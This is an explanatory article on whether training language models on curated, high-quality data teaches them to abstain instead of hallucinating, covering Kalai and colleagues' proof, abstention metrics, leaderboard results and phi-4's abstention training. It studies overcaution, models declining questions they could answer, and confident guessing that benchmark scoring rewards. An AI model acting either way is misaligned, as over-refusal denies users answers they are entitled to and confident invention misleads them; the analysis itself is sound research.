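# Does training on curated, high-quality data make language models know what they don't know?

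## What "high-quality data" and "knowing what you don't know" mean

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Its developers fit billions of numerical weights to a huge body of existing text, and the finished model can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Many of the facts in that text can be recovered from the weights alone, without a search engine or document. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. No model has all the facts, and when asked for one it lacks, a model will often present a plausible but false statement as fact, which is called a hallucination.

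It would be better for the model to abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", when it lacks the answer. A model that abstained on exactly the questions it would otherwise get wrong would be much safer to rely on than one that guesses, even if both held the same facts. One proposed way to build such a model is to use better training data, by removing errors, favoring textbooks over forum threads, and paying experts to write the example answers. Whether this works depends heavily on what "better" and "knowing its limits" mean, since each can mean several things.

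### How a model learns

Language models are first pretrained on web pages, books and code. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this in the same way for false sentences as for true ones. The resulting base model continues text competently but makes a poor assistant. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers pair prompts with the answers they want the model to imitate and train it on those answers, usually with the same next-token objective.

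Later stages typically work on the model's own output. In preference training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, people or another model compare them, and training makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader might be a test suite for code or a model trained to stand in for human judges. Unlike pretraining and SFT, which train the model on text that somebody else wrote, these later stages respond to what this particular model got right and wrong. "Curated data" usually refers to filtered pretraining text or hand-written SFT answers. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, catalogued many methods for producing abstention during fine-tuning and preference training. It found no research on abstention in pretraining, the stage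 where the model learns most of its facts.

### Signal, confidence and abstention

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual recall, includes a sample question that illustrates the differences. The model has to give the higher heating value of coal coke (roughly, how much energy the fuel releases when it burns) in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. Suppose a model does not have that number in its weights.

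The model may still have an internal signal that a user who asks once can't see. An internal signal is a measurable quantity inside the network that differs between questions the model will get right and questions it will get wrong. For example, if the model is asked the coke question fifty times, its answers might vary among 28.0, 26.2 and 23.5, while it answers Paris every time when asked for the capital of France. A small classifier that reads the network's activations might also predict the error before the model writes a word.

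A model's confidence is a number that the model states or that researchers compute from its token probabilities. The model is calibrated if that number matches how often it is right. Suppose a model wrongly answers "28.0, about 15% sure". It is still calibrated at that confidence level if 15% of the answers it labels that way are right.

Abstention is behaviour. The model writes something like "I'm not certain of the exact value" and leaves the number out.

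A model can have any one of these without the others. The model above whose answers scatter has a signal, but any one reply may still say "28.0 million Btu per short ton" without hedging. A model that gets 60% of questions right and attaches "60% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. A model fine-tuned to decline every question containing the words "to one decimal place" would correctly abstain on the coke question without using a signal or a confidence estimate. It would also abstain on questions it could have answered, which is over-refusal.

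Wen and colleagues use "abstention" more broadly than this, to include refusals of harmful requests and of questions that nobody could answer. The narrower issue here is the knowledge boundary, the line between questions a model can answer from parametric knowledge and those it cannot. The line is fuzzy. A model that produces 24.8 on three tries out of ten is on neither side of it, so researchers have to pick a cut-off.

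### True, well written, matched, marked

Suppose the coke question is a training example, with a prompt and an answer for the model to imitate. "High-quality" can mean that the answer is true, which here means it gives 24.8. It can also mean that the answer is written like a good textbook, so that it explains what a heating value is, uses units consistently and reaches the number in an orderly way. An answer can have either quality without the other. For example, a well-written explanation can end with the wrong figure, 28.0.

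Another standard is whether the answer matches what the model already knows. If the base model can produce 24.8 without help, the example belongs in knowledge-aligned data, meaning fine-tuning data whose answers contain only claims the base model already knows. If the base model cannot produce it, the example contains an unfamiliar fact, even if the answer is true and well explained. Finally, the data can show which questions the model cannot answer. The developer tests the base model on the coke question, finds that it fails, and makes "I don't know" the answer to imitate.

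An editor can judge truth and style by reading the text, but somebody has to run the model to check matching and marking, because these depend on the model's particular weights as well as the text. The 24.8 example may suit a very large model and be unfamiliar to a small one. Truth and marking can also conflict. An encyclopedia editor would reject "I don't know" as an answer to the coke question, but it may be the more useful answer to imitate for a model that doesn't know the number. At the start of pretraining the distinction hardly arises, because there is no trained model yet for the text to match.

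### The argument for "yes"

The case for curated data as a cure for hallucination goes roughly like this:

1. Models hallucinate because their training text contains false statements, which they learn to reproduce.
2. Curation removes false statements from the training text.
3. Careful authors write only what they know, and admit it when they do not know something.
4. A model that learns to predict the text of careful authors picks up their habits along with their facts.
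5. So a model that learns from well-curated text will write what it knows and stop at its own limits.

It is reasonable to believe that training on curated, high-quality data makes language models know what they don't know. A chemist who has forgotten a figure looks it up or leaves it out, while a stranger on a forum may well guess, so it seems better for a model to learn from the chemist.

Premises 1 and 2 are about truth, and alone they support only the conclusion that a model will make fewer false statements. A proof about models trained on error-free text bears on these two premises. The further conclusion that the model will abstain depends on premises 3 and 4, which are about how authors behave and what a model learns by imitating them. The argument doesn't include matching or marking, so anyone who defends it has to hold either that truth and careful writing are enough, or that matching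 and marking follow from them.

### How to keep score

Testing any of this requires counting abstentions separately from errors. On a set of N questions, let a model get c right and i wrong and abstain on a. (Some benchmarks add a fourth pile, p, for partly correct answers.) Then:

- accuracy = c / N
- coverage = the share of questions the model answers instead of abstaining = (N − a) / N
- hallucination rate = i / (N − c), the wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly
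- right minus wrong = 100 × (c − i) / N

Jackson and colleagues use these definitions of accuracy, hallucination rate and right minus wrong, which they call the Omniscience Index. Their hallucination rate is narrower than the everyday idea of how often a model makes things up. It is the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

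Here are two invented models on the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 28 | 2 |
| Abstained | 12 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Coverage | 88% | 52% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 68% | 96% |
| Hallucination rate | 28 / 40 = 70% | 2 / 50 = 4% |
| Right minus wrong | 32 | 48 |

An ordinary leaderboard reports accuracy, so it puts Model A ten points ahead. But along with its ten extra right answers, Model A gives 26 extra wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Model B is clearly better. Model A is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.38 times as much harm as a right one does good, which might be true for brainstorming but is surely false for drug doses.

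The hallucination rate means little without accuracy, though, because every abstention lowers it, including abstentions on questions the model could have answered. If Model B has the same facts as Model A, at least ten of its 48 abstentions are over-refusals, but you can't tell that from its 4% hallucination rate. A model that never answers would score 0%. Jackson and colleagues note that such a model would also get a right-minus-wrong score of zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

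Confidence needs its own measure. To compute a calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n the number in all bins together. Say Model A gave 40 of its 88 answers with 95% confidence and got 36 of those right, and gave the other 48 with 80% confidence and got 24 right. The gaps are 5 and 30 points, and the weighted average is about 19. Say Model B gave all 52 of its answers with 70% confidence. It was right on 96% of them, so its calibration error is about 26 points. Model B is the worse calibrated of the two, because it undersells itself, and it is still the one that hardly ever hallucinates.

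Calibration error also doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Many studies measure this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The model that labels everything "60% sure" scores 0.5 even though it is perfectly calibrated, while Model A scores about 0.73.

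That 0.73 is useful. If Model A abstains whenever its confidence is below 90%, it gives 40 answers, 36 right and 4 wrong, and abstains on the other 60 questions. Its hallucination rate drops from 70% to about 6%. Right minus wrong stays at 32 because half of the withheld answers were right and half were wrong, and 24 of the new abstentions are over-refusals. A stricter threshold can therefore greatly reduce the hallucination rate without any change to the weights, so a study that attributes such a drop to its training data also has to report how accuracy and over-refusal changed.

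### Accuracy and abstention in current models

Real models show the same difference. The AA-Omniscience benchmark began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if confident and states that abstaining is better than answering incorrectly. A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

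When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models had more right answers than wrong ones. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best right-minus-wrong score, 4.8. It was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but guessed less. The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, explains in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, and added new ones, so old and new scores are not directly comparable.

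Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy at 68%. Its right-minus-wrong score is 46, which implies wrong answers on about 22% of the questions and a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best right-minus-wrong score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers on fewer than 5% of the questions. Only Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a lower hallucination rate, at 4%, but it isn't in the top three for right-minus-wrong score, so its accuracy is at most roughly 48%. Carbon therefore guesses least among models with accuracy anywhere near Fable 5.1's.

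Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. On questions it cannot answer correctly, Fable 5.1 gives a wrong answer about two times in three, and Carbon does so about one time in nine. These results are close to those of the invented pair above. The two models are finished products that differ in size, pretraining text and every later stage of training, and a leaderboard cannot show how much each of these contributes to the gap.

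Size probably accounts for much of the accuracy. Among models with public weights, Artificial Analysis (2026) generally finds a strong relationship between parameter count and accuracy on the benchmark. Reliability is less closely related to size. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 on correct answers minus wrong answers because it guessed less.

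Comparisons between successive versions of one model are better controlled, since more is likely to stay the same. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Fable 5.1 had raised accuracy from its predecessor Fable 5's 65.4% to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a result, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong answers stayed level. Claude Opus 5 shows a similar pattern with a better net result. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that it gained 7 points on the benchmark over Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

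## Why error-free pretraining data still leaves a model guessing

The case for curated data starts from the claim that models hallucinate because their training text contains false statements, which is true of some hallucinations. A base model trained on many copies of a conspiracy theory may well reproduce it, and removing the copies helps. But a base model should still hallucinate even if a curator could remove every false statement from its pretraining text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a Nature paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, and put a lower limit on how often it should happen.

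A model trained only on true text can still give wrong birthdays for people whose birthdays the text leaves out. The text contains many sentences of the form "X was born on 14 March", so the model learns that a date follows "was born on". It also learns Einstein's birthday if the text gives it hundreds of times. But if the text never gives Jane Doe's, the model has no information about which date should follow, and its best prediction spreads the probability over 365 days. When it writes one of them, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

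In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the Nature paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. This only illustrates the behaviour, because the proof is about base models and DeepSeek-V3 had further training after pretraining.

### Turning a writer into a judge

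The proof compares writing true statements with telling true statements from false ones. It starts with a finite set of plausible statements, made up of the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. The number of statements in each is |V| and |E|. The training text comes from a source p, where p(x) is the probability that the source produces statement x. The source never produces an error, so p(E) = 0. The trained model is p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

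Any such model can double as a judge. To get a verdict on a statement, look up the probability the model gives it. If that is above 1/|E|, the verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". To test the judge, give it a mixture in which half the statements come from the true source and half are errors picked evenly at random. Its share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv (the subscript stands for "is it valid"). For any model and any error-free source, Kalai and colleagues proved that

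err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. Let T be the set of statements to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the difference between T's share of the model's output and its share of the true source.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model writes errors. The first is accepting a false statement. Each of the |E| false statements makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the judge accepts one only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore writes any false statement the judge accepts more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

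The judge can also err by rejecting true statements. If the rejected statements make up 20% of the true source, and therefore 10% of the test, the model must put 20% of its own probability, give or take δ, on statements below the threshold. Nearly all of that must go to errors, because there are only |V| true statements and each one below the threshold gets at most 1/|E|.

### A thousand birthdays

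In an invented example, a source mentions 1,000 people equally often and always gives the right birthday. There are 365,000 possible statements pairing a person with a date, of which 1,000 are true and 364,000 are false. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 200. It gives each learned birthday a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads 1/1,000 evenly over the year, so every date gets 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000.

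The judge accepts the 800 learned birthdays and rejects everything else, including 200 true statements. Those 200 statements make up 10% of the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. The ratio |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The 800 accepted statements make up 80% of both the source and the model's output, so δ is zero. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because one guess in 365 is right.

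Other models can escape the bound. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture by Kalai, checks the inequality against a perfect model and one that always writes "I don't know". The table below makes the same check for the thousand birthdays and adds the model a user would want. The last column is the pretraining loss, the average of −ln p̂(x) over the true source, which training is designed to reduce.

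| What the model does | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Minimum error rate | Actual error rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 800, guesses on 200 | 0.20 | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% | 8.1 |
| Knows 800, abstains on 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% | infinite |
| Always abstains | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | infinite |
| Knows all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 6.9 |

The model in the second row has the same facts as the one in the first and never makes anything up. But it gives zero probability to 200 true sentences, and the logarithm makes the penalty for each one infinite. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a knowledgeable author would write next, and that author would write a date. Having all 1,000 birthdays would lower the loss further, but the model has no way to find the missing 200, so it guesses them.

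### Why pretraining makes δ small

The argument works for any δ, not just the extreme case of zero probabilities. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 80% of the true source, but the model gives them only 70% of its probability. Multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor, slightly above one, and shrinking the rest to compensate lowers the loss. Horokh and Rizzo find that the slope of the loss with respect to this factor, at a factor of one, has exactly the size of δ. A network with billions of weights should be able to make such a crude adjustment, so if training has settled at a point where no small change helps, δ should be close to zero.

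Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It means that the model produces statements about as often as the source does, which differs from the calibration measured when scoring confidence. If the second model in the table reports 100% confidence in each of its 800 right answers and abstains on the rest, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its δ is still 0.20.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. But Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that those measurements came from a multiple-choice test, while their theory concerns freely generated text.

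### Counting the facts that appear once

The birthday example specified how many facts were missing. A developer with a real corpus has no list of the facts missing from it, but can estimate their share by counting the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 people's birthdays are mentioned only once. If you remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains that person's birthday. So another mention from the same source would have roughly a 20% chance of giving a birthday the corpus lacks.

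The judge has no information about those missing birthdays, as the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves. Since the training text never gives a missing person's birthday, one can imagine choosing the true date after training without changing the model. The judge's verdicts on that person's possible birthdays are then no better than coin flips, so it is wrong on about half of this 20% slice. That makes err_iiv at least 10%, and doubling it gives 20%. The model should therefore be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions, if people ask about each person as often as the source mentions them.

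The full result includes some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them that are facts appearing only once, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday. For N = 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, so the formula guarantees no minimum and the 20% is only an estimate. For N = 100 million and the same sr, the third term falls to 1.5 percentage points and the second is about half a point. The guaranteed minimum is then about 18% when δ is zero.

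The unavoidable errors are on facts missing from the corpus, not on facts that appear in it once. The number of once-only facts gives an estimate of how many facts are missing. An ideal learner would remember everything it had seen once, but a real network may not, which would add further errors.

The text repeats nearly all country capitals many times, so the share that appears only once is close to zero. The theorem then gives no minimum error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Spelling is easy for a different reason, which is that a model can learn regularities from millions of examples and apply them to a word it has seldom seen. It can't work out Jane Doe's birthday this way, because other people's birthdays give no information about hers.

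This account doesn't explain every hallucination. Authors advertise their papers, so most references should appear several times, on CVs and publisher pages and in other bibliographies. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the problem is how well a network stores such details.

### Why adding "I don't know" to the text is not enough

Careful authors also admit ignorance, so a curated corpus might contain many admissions of not knowing along with its facts. Kalai and colleagues conclude that removing errors and including such abstentions would not resolve most hallucinations, though they call the idea that it would a "natural conjecture."

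Their theorem counts abstention as a valid response and allows any amount of it in the corpus. The supplement describes a calibrated learner that comes very close to the minimum error rate. This learner memorises every answer in the text and abstains on each question exactly as often as the source does. When it lacks the answer and doesn't abstain, it picks one at random.

Suppose the source in the thousand-person example now writes "date of birth unknown" 30% of the time for every person. The model still has 800 birthdays and lacks 200. Asked about each person once, it abstains about 300 times, but 240 of those are over-refusals on people whose birthday it knows. It abstains on only 60 of the 200 it doesn't know and gets nearly all of the other 140 wrong, so its error rate drops from 20% to 14%. Abstaining on exactly the 200 people whose birthdays it lacks would still give the model an infinite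 loss, because the source gives dates for those people 70% of the time.

The abstentions in a corpus record what its writers didn't know. A biographer who has the birth certificate writes the date, even if the model never sees that date anywhere else. What writers don't know probably overlaps with what the model doesn't know, since people whom biographers know little about also tend to appear rarely in text. A model could learn that "date unknown" often goes with medieval peasants and seldom with film stars. That would help a little, but abstaining about obscure people is only a rough substitute for checking whether the model has learned the answer.

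### Where the result came from

Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper had already connected hallucination to facts that appear only once in the training data. Their example was a sentence about someone called Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Posts like this are full of facts that no rule would let anyone work out. If half of such posts mention a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of the posts of this kind that it writes. Kalai and Vempala separated these arbitrary facts from systematic ones such as 572 < 120,523, where a model can learn the rule and has no statistical reason to hallucinate.

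In that first version, the model only produced statements, with no questions to answer and no option to abstain, and each document contained at most one fact. The Nature paper added prompts and abstention. It also added the comparison with a judge, which extends the argument to mistakes unrelated to missing facts. For example, the old trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. After "was completely out of", it has no information about whether the sentence began with "she" or "he", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time when both are equally common.

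Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. Within the 2024 framework, they proved that it almost certainly can't if it ever writes a statement that wasn't in its training data. Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's two sets of assumptions, the minimum error rate approached zero as the corpus grew, which left some hope that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's result holds for a corpus of any size.

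This result depends heavily on the framework's assumption that all statements outside the training data are equally likely to be true, which leaves no room for a model that works out something new and correct. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination even while the model continues to go beyond its data.

The answer is much more optimistic under different assumptions. In the theory of "generation in the limit", an algorithm sees more and more valid sentences from an unknown language and has to produce new valid ones. Panigrahi (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, notes that for every countable collection of languages, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. But such an algorithm can stick to safe sentences, while a pretrained model has to match how often each thing comes up in the source.

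### What a curator can change

This argument is an inference from Kalai and colleagues' result, which doesn't cover particular ways of curating data. A corpus might contain 1,000 true mentions of birthdays, including 200 birthdays mentioned only once, plus 50 false mentions. Deleting all 50 false mentions helps because the model can no longer copy them, but the 200 birthdays mentioned once remain. The corpus now meets the theorem's assumption of error-free data, and the estimate is still 20%.

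Heavy filtering could make the guessing worse. If a curator throws out a badly written forum thread, the data will contain fewer mentions of any true birthday in that thread. Some facts that appeared twice will now appear once, and some that appeared once will be gone.

Repeating or rephrasing facts lowers the once-only count without adding any of the missing facts. If a curator copies the entire corpus, the count falls to zero, but the same birthdays are still missing and the model will guess as before. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that training examples are independent draws from the source. Copies aren't independent draws, and neither are paraphrases written from the original sentences. Only new text about people the corpus doesn't yet cover reduces the number of missing facts, though repetition may still help a real network remember what is already in the text.

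Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the hallucination rate changes with the share of training records that appear only once. They trained simple models, which predict each entry from the one before it, on samples of 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They changed how often records repeated to vary the once-only share from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

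That is half the slope one would expect if the hallucination rate equaled the minimum and δ were zero. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose with the once-only share. In these models, a 20% once-only share went with a hallucination rate closer to 10%. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot between models and datasets, so the 20% figure is best treated as a guide to which kinds of fact are risky. The Nature paper cites their work, which Kalai and Vempala reviewed, as largely corroborating the theory.

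In their second experiment, Miao and Kearns repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5% of the examples, while holding the once-only rate fixed. Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. They see this as a challenge to the usual practice of removing all duplicates. Repetition raises δ by making the model overconfident about some well-learned facts, so it invents facts less often. When they repeated every example in the simple film models, the effect cancelled out, as it should if only proportions matter.

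### How a model can get past the bound

In their preprint, under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", Kalai and colleagues respond to writers who had concluded that language models will always hallucinate. They point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached could answer what it covers, write "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would escape the bound, but only by being a terrible predictor of ordinary text.

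The assumptions also differ from real conditions in other ways. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real facts overlap and that some can be inferred from others. A post about someone's thirtieth birthday party, for example, narrows down their birth date even if no sentence states it. They also acknowledge that models might hallucinate less than the theory predicts when documents contain many facts. But Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when the training text contains errors, as real corpora do, and when users ask about things in different proportions from that text.

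Developers don't usually release base models as chatbots, so in practice it matters how later training affects δ. In a talk on the work, Vempala (2025) argued that later training destroys calibration, and that it encourages confident guessing when "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. The Nature paper therefore proposes changing how benchmarks score abstention.

Losing calibration allows a model to abstain but doesn't cause it to. Suppose the model that knows 800 birthdays is trained to answer "1 January" for the other 200 people. Its δ is now about 0.20, the same as for the model that abstains on all 200. The theorem no longer guarantees any errors, but the model still gets nearly all of those 200 birthdays wrong.

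## What models pretrained on textbook-style data do when they lack the answer

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to replace ordinary web text with textbook-like data. The series began in 2023 with *Textbooks Are All You Need*. Its developers filtered web pages for educational value and added synthetic data, which is text another language model writes to order, such as textbook chapters and exercises. They argued that better data could partly make up for a smaller model and less text. Phi-1.5 had only 1.3 billion parameters but matched the scores of much larger models, according to *It's All Training* (2026). These early claims were about test scores, which don't measure what a model does when it lacks the answer.

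Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, is a better test case because its developers wrote about this directly. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a pretraining mix of 40% synthetic text, 15% web pages rewritten by a model, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code, and 10% sources such as academic papers and books. To make the data accurate as well as well written, the developers ran tests on synthetic code, used majority votes to improve the answers to questions they had collected, and curated their web sources heavily because small errors there could badly damage the synthetic documents made from them.

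Phi-4 reasoned very well for its size. It scored 56.1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, while its teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 50.6. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4.

### Textbooks leave facts out

While choosing their data mix, Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone, repeating each source more than 20 times. They compared it with phi-3-medium, an earlier model trained on both web and synthetic text. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on a coding test but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a trivia test. When rewritten web pages made up half the data, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. Abdin and colleagues also report that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more, but they don't say by how much.

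This fits the birthday argument. A textbook chapter on British elections explains how by-elections work but leaves out most of the vote counts. A model trained on such chapters learns fewer facts, so there are more questions it can only guess at. The comparison isn't a clean test of data quality, though, because the synthetic sources and the amount of repetition changed along with the share of web text. Abdin and colleagues kept some web text in phi-4's training data largely to give the model factual knowledge.

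### How phi-4 learned to abstain

Abdin and colleagues write that, without any countermeasure, phi-4 "would almost never admit to ignorance". Asked for the 297th-highest-ranked tennis player, it would invent a plausible answer. They had designed pretraining to pack in as much information as possible, and left teaching the model its limits for later. Their result shows that a model can be trained on very carefully curated data and still hardly ever abstain. They had no otherwise identical model trained on ordinary web text, so we can't tell from this whether textbook-style data makes a model guess more.

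Their remedy came after pretraining:

1. They took trivia questions and ran phi-4 on each one several times to estimate how often it was right.
2. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a reply admitting ignorance. It also wrote a bogus version of the question that sounded real but had no known answer, plus a reply admitting ignorance to that. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" might become a question about an invented Edgar Greenwood.
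3. For SFT, they paired a question with the correct answer if phi-4 was usually right, and with the admission of ignorance if it was usually wrong. Bogus questions always got the admission.
4. For preference training, they ranked the correct answer above the admission wherever phi-4 was sometimes right, and the admission above a wrong answer wherever it was sometimes wrong.

If phi-4 gets a question right on three tries out of ten, the question produces two kinds of preference pair for training, one favoring the right answer over abstaining and one favoring abstaining over a wrong answer.

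GPT-4o writes the admissions from a prompt saying that it may well know the answer but should imagine being a model that doesn't. A model that knows more than phi-4 can therefore supply the wording, but only phi-4's own attempts show which questions need an admission.

Examples of this kind and safety examples together made up only about 1% of the pairs in the first round of preference training and 5% in the second.

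### Fewer wrong answers and a lower score

One SimpleQA question asks how many more votes Freeman Freeman-Thomas won than George Sandys in the 1906 Bodmin by-election. Abdin and colleagues say that small models can answer only 5–10% of such questions. During post-training, phi-4 attempted fewer and fewer of them, which greatly reduced its hallucinations but also lowered its SimpleQA score. The base model outscored Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 2.5 14B (5.4), but phi-4 scored only 3.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 3.0 in its final version.

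The benchmark uses an F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions attempted. With c right answers out of N questions, it works out to

F1 = 2c / (N + number attempted)

Abdin and colleagues give an invented example of how this can penalise better behaviour. The table adds the measures used earlier for Models A and B.

| Out of 100 questions | Always guesses | Usually abstains |
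|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | 94 | 3 |
| Abstained | 0 | 94 |
| F1 | 12 / 200 = 6.0% | 6 / 106 = 5.7% |
| Hallucination rate | 94 / 94 = 100% | 3 / 97 = 3% |
| Right minus wrong | −88 | 0 |

F1 gives only a little credit for abstaining. Going from 100 attempts to six cuts the denominator only from 200 to 106. Losing three of the six right answers halves the numerator, which outweighs avoiding 91 wrong answers.

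The scores also give a rough estimate of how many right answers phi-4 lost by abstaining. If the base model attempted nearly every question, its F1 was about the same as its accuracy, so it got more than 5.4% right. The finished model's F1 of 3.0 means it got at most 3.0% right, so it lost more than 40% of the base model's right answers. Abdin and colleagues point out that some right answers from a model that always guesses are just luck, and losing those matters little. The other lost answers would be over-refusals, and F1 can't separate the two.

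The finished model still sometimes invents a biography when asked "Who is X?" about a plausible human name, even though the bogus trivia questions included made-up people. Perhaps what it learned from trivia didn't fully carry over to open-ended requests. Abdin and colleagues blame the model's size and suggest adding a search engine, but they don't expect to eliminate factual hallucinations.

### Putting refusals into pretraining

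In *It's All Training*, the French company PleIAs and its academic partners describe turning 58,698 Wikipedia articles into SYNTH, a synthetic corpus made up largely of questions, reasoning and answers. They trained small models on it with no later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the part of the corpus meant to teach facts, 20% of the examples respond to absurd, ambiguous or otherwise flawed questions with a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The researchers argue that without these examples, the corpus would teach a model always to answer, because every question in it would come with a confident answer taken from an article.

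They then asked their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion at a time, what it knew about various subjects. It abstained on 20% of subjects from the training articles and on 67% of subjects from 600 other Wikipedia articles. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses a similar number of parameters at a time, abstained on only 7% of those other subjects.

This is the best evidence here that pretraining data can teach a model something about its limits. But the gap between 67% and 7% exaggerates the difference in self-knowledge. OLMoE had less reason to abstain, because its training data probably covered many more of these subjects. When it answered, 81% of its checkable claims were right, compared with 62% for the SYNTH model.

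The rise in the SYNTH model's refusal rate from 20% to 67% is more informative. In SYNTH, refusals go with particular kinds of question, unlike the evenly spread "date of birth unknown" entries in the birthday example, and the model may have extended that pattern to unfamiliar subjects. Its refusals are still a rough guide to what it knows, since it gave answers for about a third of the unfamiliar subjects, and 38% of the checkable claims it made about them were false.

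The model's hedging is also only loosely related to its errors. SYNTH's reasoning passages contain symbols for "certain" and "uncertain", and the model trained on them writes these symbols too. Wikipedia supported about 50% of its claims when the "certain" symbols dominated and 41% when the "uncertain" ones did. For the smallest model, with 56 million parameters, the figure was 17% in both cases.

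The PleIAs team added the refusals deliberately. A corpus of equally true and well-written answers without refusals would better test whether textbook quality is enough, and the team expected that version to fail.

### What the surveys rely on

Some surveys are much more optimistic about curation. In *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call data management a promising solution to hallucination. They cite experiments on fine-tuning data, but for pretraining they only note that the developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and Falcon curated their corpora, which doesn't show that curation reduced hallucination.

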